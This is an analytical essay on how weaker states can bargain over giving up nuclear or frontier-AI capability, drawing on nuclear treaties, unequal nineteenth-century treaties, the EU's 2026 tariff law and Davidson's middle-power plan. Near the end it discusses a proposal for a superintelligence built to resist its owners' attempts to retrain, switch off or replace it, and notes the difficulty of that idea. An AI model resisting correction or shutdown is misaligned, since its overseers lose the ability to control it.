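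Verification can replace trust only if someone can act on what the inspectors find. If a weaker state surrendered its border forts and its neighbour then moved an army past them, inspectors could report it within an hour, but the weaker state would still have lost the forts. Ukraine faced a similar problem after giving up nuclear weapons, as did Libya after giving up its nuclear programme. Inspection is more useful when a concession can be split into small steps, because the weaker side can stop at the first broken promise while it still has most of its strength.

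Shared institutions have the same limitation. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, but the war continued. The US Supreme Court did stop the 2025 tariffs, because an American president depends on American courts and officials in a way that Stalin never depended on the League. But the court was enforcing American law, not a promise to Japan. A promise in the stronger side's own legislation may therefore protect a weaker state more than one in an international agreement, because more people would have to agree to break it. A legislature can still make a promise nearly worthless without breaking it, as Congress did to Hawaii's sugar growers in 1890.

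Reputation may do more than either, as the experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests. The neighbour would gain 72 a year by breaking its promise about the forts. If twenty other states would then refuse deals worth 5 a year each, the neighbour would lose 100 and do better to keep its promise. If only ten of them were still strong enough to refuse, it would lose 50 and do better to break it. Each state that gives up its own forts therefore makes the stronger side's promises to the others a little less reliable.

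## Giving up a technology in exchange for benefits

A technology can protect a weaker state, much as a line of forts does. A more capable counterpart may offer that state money, energy or medicine in exchange for ending work on a technology that could close the gap between them. The main precedents involve nuclear weapons.

### Four nuclear bargains

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto punishment for a country that broke the rules. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

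Moscow objected to the order of the steps in the American plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States scrapped them, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Moscow proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and that the two sides settle the controls later. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the Soviet Union saw the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The two sides reached no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

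Later American and Soviet governments gave up on joint ownership and negotiated narrower limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the argument that a wider treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the superpowers' first draft of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) simply banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them refused to accept a permanent division into haves and have-nots unless they got something in return. The final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

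The civilian help arrived, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises all still have their weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Today nine countries have the bomb, though about 40 could build it. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also had American or Soviet protection. The help may even have encouraged the spread of weapons in places, since some studies find that countries receiving it were more likely to seek them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most supplier governments decided to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. Many countries without nuclear weapons concluded that the disarmament promise was empty, and in 2017 they adopted a separate treaty banning the weapons.

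Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996 and received reactor fuel, debt relief and American money for dismantling missiles.

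Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions, money and weapons, but not troops. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum a monument to short-sightedness and said that only NATO membership would make the country safe. Bill Clinton, who had signed for the United States, has also expressed regret. But Ukraine was nearly bankrupt in 1994 and would have faced pressure from both Washington and Moscow if it had kept the nuclear missiles on its territory. It could not have fired them, so what it gave up was the chance to build a working deterrent, which might have taken a year or more.

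In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya agreed to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for an end to its isolation. American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and bomb designs within weeks. By 2006 Washington had lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. Neither Washington nor London had promised to keep Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in power. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

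North Korea's foreign ministry concluded that the 2003 deal had been a way of disarming Libya before invading it. Libya had been years away from a bomb, so keeping its nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi. But a government deciding whether to disarm cares less about that than about how Libya's counterparts behaved once they had less to fear from it.

The NPT has lasted better than the other two agreements, partly because its members keep some leverage. They keep their reactors and scientists and can leave on three months' notice. Ukraine and Libya gave up most of their leverage within a few years and could not easily get it back.

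### A pact that enforces itself

Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain over AI. In each period, a leader and a laggard each choose whether to pay for research, which can produce an advance but can also cause an accident that hurts both. Any advance by whoever is ahead may be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes an advance, it gives the laggard one older advance, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader withholds an advance before then, or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and both sides go back to competing.

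If the laggard agrees not to race, it gets tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents. Neither side needs a court to enforce the deal, because the laggard stays close enough to the leader to make its threat of racing believable.

Cash payments can also fail because of the commitment problem. The leader would pull further ahead each year, and once the laggard was no longer a threat, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, and a leader that expected this response would stop paying earlier still. However, Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works.

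In one of their examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing an advance. Each advance is worth 0.9 per period, which the two states split if both have it. Each new advance by the leading state has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research causes accidents that cost both states 0.25 per period on average. Both states value the next period at 95% of the current one. The table gives the results. A negative figure means a state would do better to break the pact.

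| Advances behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The pact works only when the laggard is two advances behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to take its chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader prefers to keep its newest advance to itself, which brings an extra 0.45 per period forever, worth 9 after discounting. The leader is not afraid enough of losing the race that follows to give up that gain.

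These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would not share, whatever the size of the gap. If ordinary advances were worth very little, a laggard far enough behind would drop out without a deal, and if they were worth too much, the two would race however large the gap.

Stafford and Trager see the history of the NPT as an example of the middle case. The nuclear powers offered help because several countries were close to building a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they weren't close to building one. The pact can also survive poor monitoring, because a laggard that does research in secret still has to pay for it, and an accident may expose the research.

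The 2022 paper is a preliminary draft, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published it, gives the same result on its page for *The IAEA Solution*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), published later that year, does not overturn this result. It models when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up, while a very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners on safety. The laggards most likely to cause an accident may therefore be the least willing to accept the pact.

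### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing means giving others access to AI systems, computing power or income from AI, often in return for restraint or support. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) finds that some people support it because they want faster growth in poorer countries, and others because they want those countries to have more control over the technology they use. Governments of leading countries may want allies, customers or support for their preferred rules.

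A country that is considering such an offer should ask what it would still have if the leader stopped sharing:

| What the leader shares | Examples | What the recipient keeps afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means of building AI | Chips, data, training methods | The knowledge, and the chips until they wear out |
| Finished AI systems | Apps, hosted models, downloadable models | Only the downloaded models |
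| Money | A share of company profits or tax revenue | Whatever it has saved or invested |

Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use benefit sharing to push weaker countries into policies against their interests. Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities, and it may be unnecessary if markets would distribute the benefits anyway. Leading states may also be unwilling to share anything valuable.

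Access to finished systems is easy to withdraw. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order cited national security but did not explain the concern.

Sharing benefits is different from sharing power. If a country that leads in AI supplies another with cancer drugs designed by its AI, the recipient becomes healthier but not much harder to coerce. Giving the recipient a veto over some uses of the leader's most advanced AI, or strong defences against cyberattacks, changes the balance of power between them. Some benefits also bring power, such as a large income that the leader cannot cut off.

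A country with little prospect of building frontier AI gives up little by promising not to, so it can reasonably accept benefits alone. A country with a serious AI programme would be giving up a means of protecting itself, so it should ask for some power in return, or for benefits that the leader cannot take back.

Leaders have the most reason to refuse those requests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores ways for the United States to make its promises believable, such as placing valuable assets with a third party and forfeiting them if it breaks its word. According to the paper, Washington is currently very unlikely to agree to anything of the kind.

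### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much larger bargain. An "entente" of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's strategy. Eventually even the coalition's rivals would do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

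Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

That last aim is an example of Gruber's "go-it-alone power". Once the coalition stops selling chips to outsiders, a country may be right to join and still end up worse off than when it could buy them on an open market. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring enormous benefits, so members could instead gain overall. A country should compare membership with the old open market as well as with staying out.

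The physicist Max Tegmark opposes the proposal for a different reason. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that if the United States races China to build AI that matches or exceeds people, "the only winners will be machines". In his view, a military advantage is worthless to a coalition that cannot control the systems providing it. Amodei has since moved partway towards this concern, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His plan includes seeking cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

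Other proposals would require more of the leading states. Under "Chips for Peace", a framework published by LawAI, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous advances while everyone keeps access to existing AI. A lagging state has less to fear from a halt that also binds the leader, although it would still be behind when the halt ended.

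### What poorer countries might ask for

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) criticise the whole debate on behalf of what they call the Global Majority, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that "sharing" can be another name for dependence, and that it can hide the fact that the profits came partly from resources taken from the countries now receiving a share.

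They point to earlier promises of this kind. Under several agreements, poorer countries give researchers access to genetic material, such as virus samples, and are supposed to share in the results. These countries have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, including those needed in a pandemic. Governments also declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but poorer countries have gained little from space technology.

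Wiaterek and Snoeij want weaker states to bargain instead of waiting for generosity. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and could demand access to frontier models and help in building its own. Such bargaining power is a better basis for a deal than the leader's goodwill, but few countries have a market of that size. The rest would have to bargain together, and a leader could try to split them with separate offers.

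By early December 2026, no government had adopted the entente or any other agreement to give up frontier AI in exchange for AI benefits. The United States had put parts of these ideas into practice on its own by restricting chip exports to China and attaching conditions to chip deals such as the one with the United Arab Emirates. UN members had agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which does not commit them to share anything.

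A slowdown also lacked official support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's development and keep American dominance. Moscow had made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. The American and Chinese governments have an official dialogue on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

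### When a rival is about to deploy

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy AI of decisive power within two years. It could accept this, try to negotiate terms beforehand, or threaten the rival in order to stop or delay the deployment.

Great powers only occasionally accept a threat to their position. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union itself broke up without a major war. Smaller countries usually have no choice but to accept such threats. Acceptance avoids a conflict now, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how carefully to proceed and what to use the system for.

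Threats can escalate, as they did against Iran. To keep it from building a nuclear bomb, other countries first imposed sanctions. The United States and Israel then used a computer virus to wreck some of its centrifuges, and in 2025 they bombed its nuclear sites. Sanctions and sabotage usually delay a determined state without stopping it, and they would work less well against a country with a larger economy than Iran's.

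The main argument for an agreement is that the other two choices are dangerous. An agreement would need at least two parts. The rival would first have to show that its system reliably does what its developers intend, which is something almost everyone wants. The two sides would also have to agree on what the system may be used for. Many uses fall between medical research, which would be easy to accept, and spreading one government's ideology, which would not, such as physics research that could lead to cheap energy or to new weapons.

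Inspectors could track large stocks of chips and the work of leading researchers, and both governments might have to approve any very large training run. Nobody yet knows whether such measures would be enough. An agreement also has to be made before deployment, because afterward the rival may have no reason to keep it. A smaller country has little hope of negotiating one alone, but it may have something a great power needs, such as a chip factory or a vote in a coalition, and could demand a say in the agreement in return.

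### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Inspectors can count missiles and the warheads on them. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how inspectors kept constant watch at certain facilities and checked every vehicle or container large enough to hold a forbidden item. AI models, by contrast, are files that anyone with access can copy.

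*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) draws on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not spread through the whole economy. A power reactor looks different from a bomb factory, but a data centre that designs drugs may look the same as one that designs weapons. Inspectors who could tell the two data centres apart might also learn other secrets.

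Nuclear weapons also deter in small numbers. A country that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities gains much less from its thousandth warhead than from its tenth, so an arms race can stop without leaving the side with fewer weapons defenceless. There is no known level of AI capability that would similarly be enough to deter an enemy. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If that is roughly right, second-best AI may not deter anyone. A laggard with nuclear weapons would still have those as a deterrent, unless the leader could use its AI to neutralise them.

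A lead in AI may compound, through faster research as well as through the economic growth that Davidson describes. This is the most serious difference for Stafford and Trager's pact, because their model gives both states the same chance of an advance, however far apart they are. Suppose the leader's AI raises its chance from 40% to 80% per period, while the laggard's stays at 40%. A laggard two advances behind then has well under a 1% chance of winning a race, instead of 24%. The leader can still hand over older advances on schedule, but it has little to fear from the laggard's threat to race again, which was one of its main reasons to continue. To preserve that threat, the leader would have to share the systems that speed up its research, which means sharing power.

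A country that leaves the NPT can resume nuclear physics roughly where it stopped, but a country that leaves an AI pact after five years may find that the leader's systems have done decades' worth of research in the meantime. A country in such a pact would therefore do better to keep its research teams and computing power in working order, if the pact allows it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build AI far beyond human ability on widely available hardware. A ban would then be much harder to verify, and a country that had stopped development could restart more easily. This could help the laggard, because the leader would have more reason to keep providing benefits in exchange for restraint.

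## Accepting with safeguards

A weaker state that cannot safely refuse an offer, or does not want to, can still limit the harm of accepting it. Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and China signed treaties with stronger Western powers in the nineteenth century on similar terms but with very different results.

### Three unequal treaties

China signed first, after losing a war with Britain that began over the opium trade. In the 1842 Treaty of Nanking, it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and promised to pay 21 million silver dollars. A supplementary treaty the next year fixed its tariffs at about 5% and let British officials, instead of Chinese courts, try British subjects accused of crimes. It also entitled Britain to any privilege that China later gave another country.

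When the British envoy John Bowring came to Bangkok in 1855, the government of King Mongkut of Siam agreed to terms within weeks. It accepted a 3% limit on import duties, British consular courts and an end to the royal trading monopolies.

In 1858 the American consul in Japan, Townsend Harris, warned that the British and French fleets then fighting China would soon arrive with harsher demands. Japan signed a treaty that fixed its tariffs, mostly at 20%, and put Americans in Japan under American consular courts. In return for signing early, Japan got a treaty ban on opium imports. China had long banned opium, but later that year it had to legalise the trade. In 1866, after Western warships had gathered near Osaka, Japan had to cut most of its tariffs to about 5%.

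| | Japan | Siam | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First unequal treaty** | 1858 | 1855 | 1842 |
| **Recovered control of tariffs** | 1911 | 1927, for the most part | 1929–30 |
| **Recovered legal jurisdiction** | 1899 | 1937–38 | 1943, over Britons and Americans |
| **Territory given up** | Its claim to Sakhalin, in exchange for other islands | Laos, western Cambodia and four Malay states | Hong Kong, Taiwan and a large area north of the Amur, among others |

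Japan's treaty allowed either side to ask for a revision from 1872. A large Japanese delegation toured America and Europe from 1871 to 1873 but came home without a revision, because Western governments would not put their citizens under laws they did not recognise. Japan then wrote new criminal, civil and commercial codes on European models, adopted a constitution and built a modern army. Britain agreed in 1894 to close its consular courts five years later, and the other powers followed. The government that signed the treaty in 1858 had done so without the emperor's approval, which gave its enemies a cause, and they overthrew it within ten years.

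Siam signed similar treaties with France, the United States and several smaller countries, so that no single power would dominate its trade. Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn hired foreign advisers from many countries, replaced local lords with salaried officials and built railways. Siam still lost its outer provinces, some of them after French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893. In 1909 it ceded four Malay states to Britain in exchange for a railway loan and more authority over British subjects.

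China had less time to reform. A civil war from 1850 to 1864 killed perhaps 20 million people, and Britain and France attacked again in 1856. Officials later built arsenals and shipyards and had some Western technical books translated, but much of the court opposed wider reform. In 1895 Japan defeated China and imposed an unequal treaty of its own.

A revision clause also worked against China. Its 1844 treaty with the United States could be revised after twelve years. Britain claimed that its entitlement to any privilege China gave other countries included this right, and in 1854 it asked for much wider access. China's refusal was one of the grievances behind the Second Opium War.

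### What the treaties did to growth

In a 2005 paper, the economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated how much Japan gained from trade itself. Japan had been almost closed to foreign trade, so its prices just before it opened show what goods were worth without trade. Suppose a country's imports would have cost 12 at those old prices, and its exports were worth 4. Trade has then brought the country goods worth a net 8 at those prices.

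The true gain is smaller than 8 because the calculation leaves out a loss. When farmers switch from rice to silk because foreigners pay well for silk, their new output is worth less at the old prices than their old output was.

Bernhofen and Brown used prices from 1851–1853. Japan hardly traded in those years, so they took its trade from 1868 to 1875 and scaled it back to the size of the earlier economy. They found that trade could have raised Japan's income by at most 8 to 9% of GDP. The figure leaves out the political disadvantages of the treaties and anything Japan learned from foreigners.

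Ruixue Jia's *The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (2014) compares Chinese treaty ports with other places on the coast or the Yangtze River from the eighteenth century to the present. The treaty ports grew faster after they opened, lost that advantage while China was largely closed under Mao, and grew faster again after the reforms of 1978.

Foreign powers presumably asked for the harbours with the best prospects, which would make the treaties look more beneficial than they were. Jia therefore checked whether the future ports were already growing faster than other places before they opened, and found no sign that they were. But some of the ports' growth came from people moving in from elsewhere, so comparing ports with other places cannot show whether China as a whole gained.

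Learning may have mattered more than trade. Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein tested this in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024). They compared the wording of British patents with descriptions of industries to measure how much each industry stood to gain from the new technology. They also counted the technical books available in different languages.

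Exports shifted towards the industries with the most to gain from the technology only in countries whose people could read about it in their own language. Japan's exports did not shift this way until its government had sponsored enough translation and technical writing to match what German readers had in 1870.

Japan was also building schools, banks and railways in those years, and any of these could have helped its industry. But there is no obvious reason they would have helped most in the industries closest to British patents, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that the translations helped. It also fits Bernhofen and Brown's small estimate, since a one-time gain of 8 or 9% cannot account for Japan's rise from a country that had to accept foreign courts to one that defeated Russia in 1905.

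### The kingdoms that did not survive

Japan and Siam are famous partly because they stayed independent, so studying them alone makes their methods look safer than they were. Suppose twenty kingdoms sign unequal treaties and ten of them modernise. Only three of the twenty stay independent, and all three modernised. Anyone who studies only those three may miss that modernising failed for the other seven kingdoms that tried it.

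Hawaii adopted a written constitution in 1840 and gained formal recognition from Britain and France in 1843, but still lost its independence. Korea signed an unequal treaty with Japan in 1876, hired foreign advisers and started reforms, but Japan annexed it in 1910. Vietnam signed away its southern provinces to France in 1862 and was a French protectorate by the mid-1880s.

Siam was also lucky in its location. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Good government alone would probably not have been enough to keep Siam independent.

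The estimates of economic gain have a similar bias. A country that kept control of its own affairs gained an estimated 8% in income from opening. That gain would not justify a 20% chance of losing 50% of income, which is an expected loss of 10%.

### The EU's law with an end date

The European Union used several safeguards when it carried out its side of the 2025 tariff deal with the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1455* (2026) removed EU duties on American industrial goods from 1 July 2026 and let in set quantities of some American food at reduced rates. In return, the United States had promised to cap its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the exchange unequal and said he would not have made the deal this way, according to Lider's *Carinski sporazum sa SAD-om*.

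The law has these protections:

- **Expiry:** The concessions end on 31 December 2029 unless the EU passes a new law to extend them.
- **Monitoring:** From January 2027 the European Commission has to report every three months on how imports from the United States have changed. It also has to publish a full assessment by the end of June 2029.
- **Import surges:** The Commission can bring duties back if a flood of American goods seriously harms European producers. Three member states together, or the industry itself, can make it investigate.
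- **Suspension:** The Commission can withdraw some or all of the concessions if the United States breaks the deal, or if there is good reason to think it will.
- **Steel and aluminium:** The Commission can restore duties on American steel and aluminium goods if, on 31 December 2026, Washington still charges more than 15% on European products made with those metals.

Monitoring matters more than usual here, because the EU adopted the law without an assessment of its likely economic effects.

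Only the expiry is automatic. To suspend concessions, the Commission has to decide to act and submit its plan to a committee of member states. That is still much faster than passing a new law, which took about ten months in this case.

In March, the European Parliament had wanted a "sunrise" clause, under which the EU's concessions would start only once the United States had complied, and an expiry date of 31 March 2028, according to RegFollower. President Trump then threatened "much higher" tariffs if the EU had not removed its duties by 4 July, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). The final law has no sunrise clause, and the concessions last 21 months longer than Parliament had proposed. One advantage of the later date is that the EU can decide on an extension after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

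The steel clause faces the first test. Three weeks after the two sides agreed the deal in July 2025, Washington added 407 categories of goods containing steel or aluminium, such as washing machines, to the list of goods subject to a 50% tariff on their metal content. In ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026), the EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that by 30 November 2026 about three-quarters of such products were back under the 15% ceiling, but €22 billion of EU exports still faced higher tariffs. It is unclear how much the threat of suspension contributed to this improvement, because the United States began revising the list in April, before the law existed.

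If the remaining tariffs are still in place at the end of the year, the Commission will have the power to act. The law required it to report on these tariffs by 1 December, and on 30 November Šefčovič promised a report by the end of the year.

The EU had not used the suspension clause by early December. After Washington proposed its next round of tariffs in November, Lange argued in *Neue US-Zölle* that the Commission must use the clause if the United States breaks the deal, because Europe's concessions are "no blank cheque". The Slovak economy minister, Denisa Saková, thought it too early to discuss countermeasures while talks continued, according to TASR's *Saková*. The proposed rate for the EU is within the 15% ceiling, so the United States may not have broken that promise. But an unused clause deters only if Washington believes the Commission and the member states would accept the consequences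 of using it.

### What each safeguard needs

An expiry date helps whichever side is in the stronger position when the date arrives. When Hawaii's sugar treaty came up for renewal, for example, the United States could ask for Pearl Harbor. A weaker state should therefore set an end date only if it expects to be able to do without the deal by then. It does better still if the date applies only to what it gives.

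Staged delivery means handing over a concession in parts and stopping if the other side breaks its word. Suppose a weak state owes concessions worth 100 to a stronger side that would gain 15 by cheating. If the state hands over everything at once, the stronger side loses nothing by cheating afterwards. If the state delivers ten instalments of 10, the stronger side loses the remaining 70 if it cheats after the third. It loses only 10 if it cheats after the ninth, so the last instalment has to be larger than 15, or both sides have to want another deal afterwards. No single instalment should include the weak state's means of resisting, such as the border forts in the earlier example.

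A second supplier works like insurance. Suppose keeping one costs a country an extra 2 a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off by the main supplier from 50 to 20. The expense is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above about 7% a year, even before counting the better terms the country can demand. The second supplier must be able to expand quickly and must not answer to the same government as the first. A third-country clause can rule out this option.

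The EU is trying to widen its choices in this way. Infobae's *Ministros UE abordarán con representante de EEUU relación tras anuncio de nuevos* (2026) reports that officials pointed to recent trade pacts with Mexico and Indonesia. According to TASR's *Šefčovič*, the Commission planned to propose measures against high-risk dependencies in December. New trade pacts take years to change where companies buy and sell, so they offer little protection against a tariff that starts next month.

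Local learning worked in Japan because the government made foreign knowledge usable by people who read only Japanese, and because that knowledge stayed useful for decades. A weaker state also has to learn faster than the leader advances. If its engineers need a year to master what the leader's systems discover in a month, they will fall further behind even if they work as hard as Japan's did. They may still learn enough to inspect what the state is buying, which is useful.

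Collective bargaining depends on how a group shares its losses. Suppose three countries would each gain 10 by standing firm against a tariff threat, but the resulting trade war would cost two of them 2 each and the third 20. Together they would make a net gain of 6, but the third would make a net loss of 10. It will give in unless the other two pay it more than 10 of their combined net gain of 16.

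Lider reports Lange's view that the EU had this problem in 2025. The 27 members did not agree on how much conflict with Washington they could bear, which weakened their position from the start. Trump had also linked tariffs to European defence and support for Ukraine, so members that felt most exposed to Russia had the most to lose. Few groups of states are more organised than a customs union with a single negotiator, so looser coalitions are likely to have more trouble.

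### Selling leverage while it lasts

All of these safeguards require some leverage. In the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson has proposed a plan for middle powers, such as Britain, the larger EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to use their leverage before they lose it. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and thinks the United States could then come to produce almost everything the world makes.

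Middle powers have bargaining power because the United States is not certain to win its race with China. Suppose winning is worth 100 to Washington, and its allies' chips, machines and diplomatic support raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Their help is then worth 10. It will be worth nothing once the race is decided, so the allies need compensation, or a promise that Washington cannot break, before then.

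Davidson wants weaker states to ask for continued access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. He suggests that they host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, and build up factories, robotics and energy. He advises them against building their own frontier models, because he thinks catching up would be too hard.

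Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries rich. AI produces more when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain would go to those workers and to the owners of the factories and brands. The argument weakens if AI becomes able to design and run new factories quickly, since the United States could then build its own.

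The hardest part of the plan is the threat it relies on. Davidson argues that middle powers need a credible alternative, and that China is the only one. If the United States denied them its AI and China offered access, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. He admits that this is far from anything governments would now consider.

A country that relies on American troops might lose more by switching than by going without the best AI. If it would lose 30 by switching and 20 by going without, Washington can ignore its threat to switch. If going without would mean a loss of 50, perhaps because the country could no longer defend its power grid, the threat becomes believable. Washington may also remove the option in advance. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, aims to make allies apply the same limits as the United States on selling chipmaking technology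 to China, which would affect the Dutch firm ASML most. Šefčovič objected to it at the end of November, saying allies should agree on such controls rather than have them imposed.

Davidson also recommends using American AI widely, so that the companies that make it would lose more by cutting a country off. I think this could easily backfire, because a country that provides 3% of a company's sales can run its whole government on that company's models. Heavy use strengthens a middle power only if that country can replace the service, or if many countries would leave together.

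For a later stage, he suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke its commitments. These would address the commitment problem directly by letting the allies punish a breach. But they would also give several governments the power to cause a catastrophe by mistake, and the United States seems unlikely to agree to them.

If the United States pulls far ahead anyway, Davidson's fallback is to have superintelligence designed so that it refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. But a binding version would have to survive every attempt by Americans to retrain, switch off or replace the system, so Americans would have to transfer real power to an AI permanently. Inspectors would also have to judge who would win a struggle between that AI and its owners,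 which is much harder than checking its training. Davidson expects any such transfer to be gradual, and wants middle powers to begin now with smaller requests, such as seeing the rules that govern AI systems used by the American government.

### Deals that are possible only before the outcome is known

Homeowners can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to states that do not yet know which of them will dominate after a rapid advance in AI. In its main example, the United States and China have equal chances of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and whichever loses will have 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

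Suppose each side cares about proportions, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth the same to each side as a certain 100, so both would much prefer a certain 5,000. The table extends the example to uneven odds, with the two sides dividing 10,000 units.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most the laggard could get |
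| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

An even split remains possible until the leader's chance passes about 92%, after which the range of possible deals shrinks quickly. The laggard would benefit from settling before that point. The table gives only the limits of a deal, and a leader with more bargaining skill would keep most of what lies between them.

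The result depends heavily on how the leader values a huge prize. If the leader values every unit equally, it will gamble, because an even chance of 10,000 is worth slightly more to it than a certain 5,000. In this example, a state with no chance of winning has nothing to trade. It would have to offer its influence over who wins, as in Davidson's plan.

Enforcement is the other weakness, since the winner will later want to keep everything. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to cheat safely, or jointly build an AI-run force to uphold the agreement. Forethought is unsure whether either would work.

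A more modest agreement would cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and leave the rest for later talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if one side is much stronger when talks resume, the new terms will favor it, and both sides may race to gain the advantage before then.

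### When waiting is better

People who sign early may give up something before they understand its value. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A weak state could make the same mistake if it accepted a fixed income today in exchange for its claim on future AI wealth.

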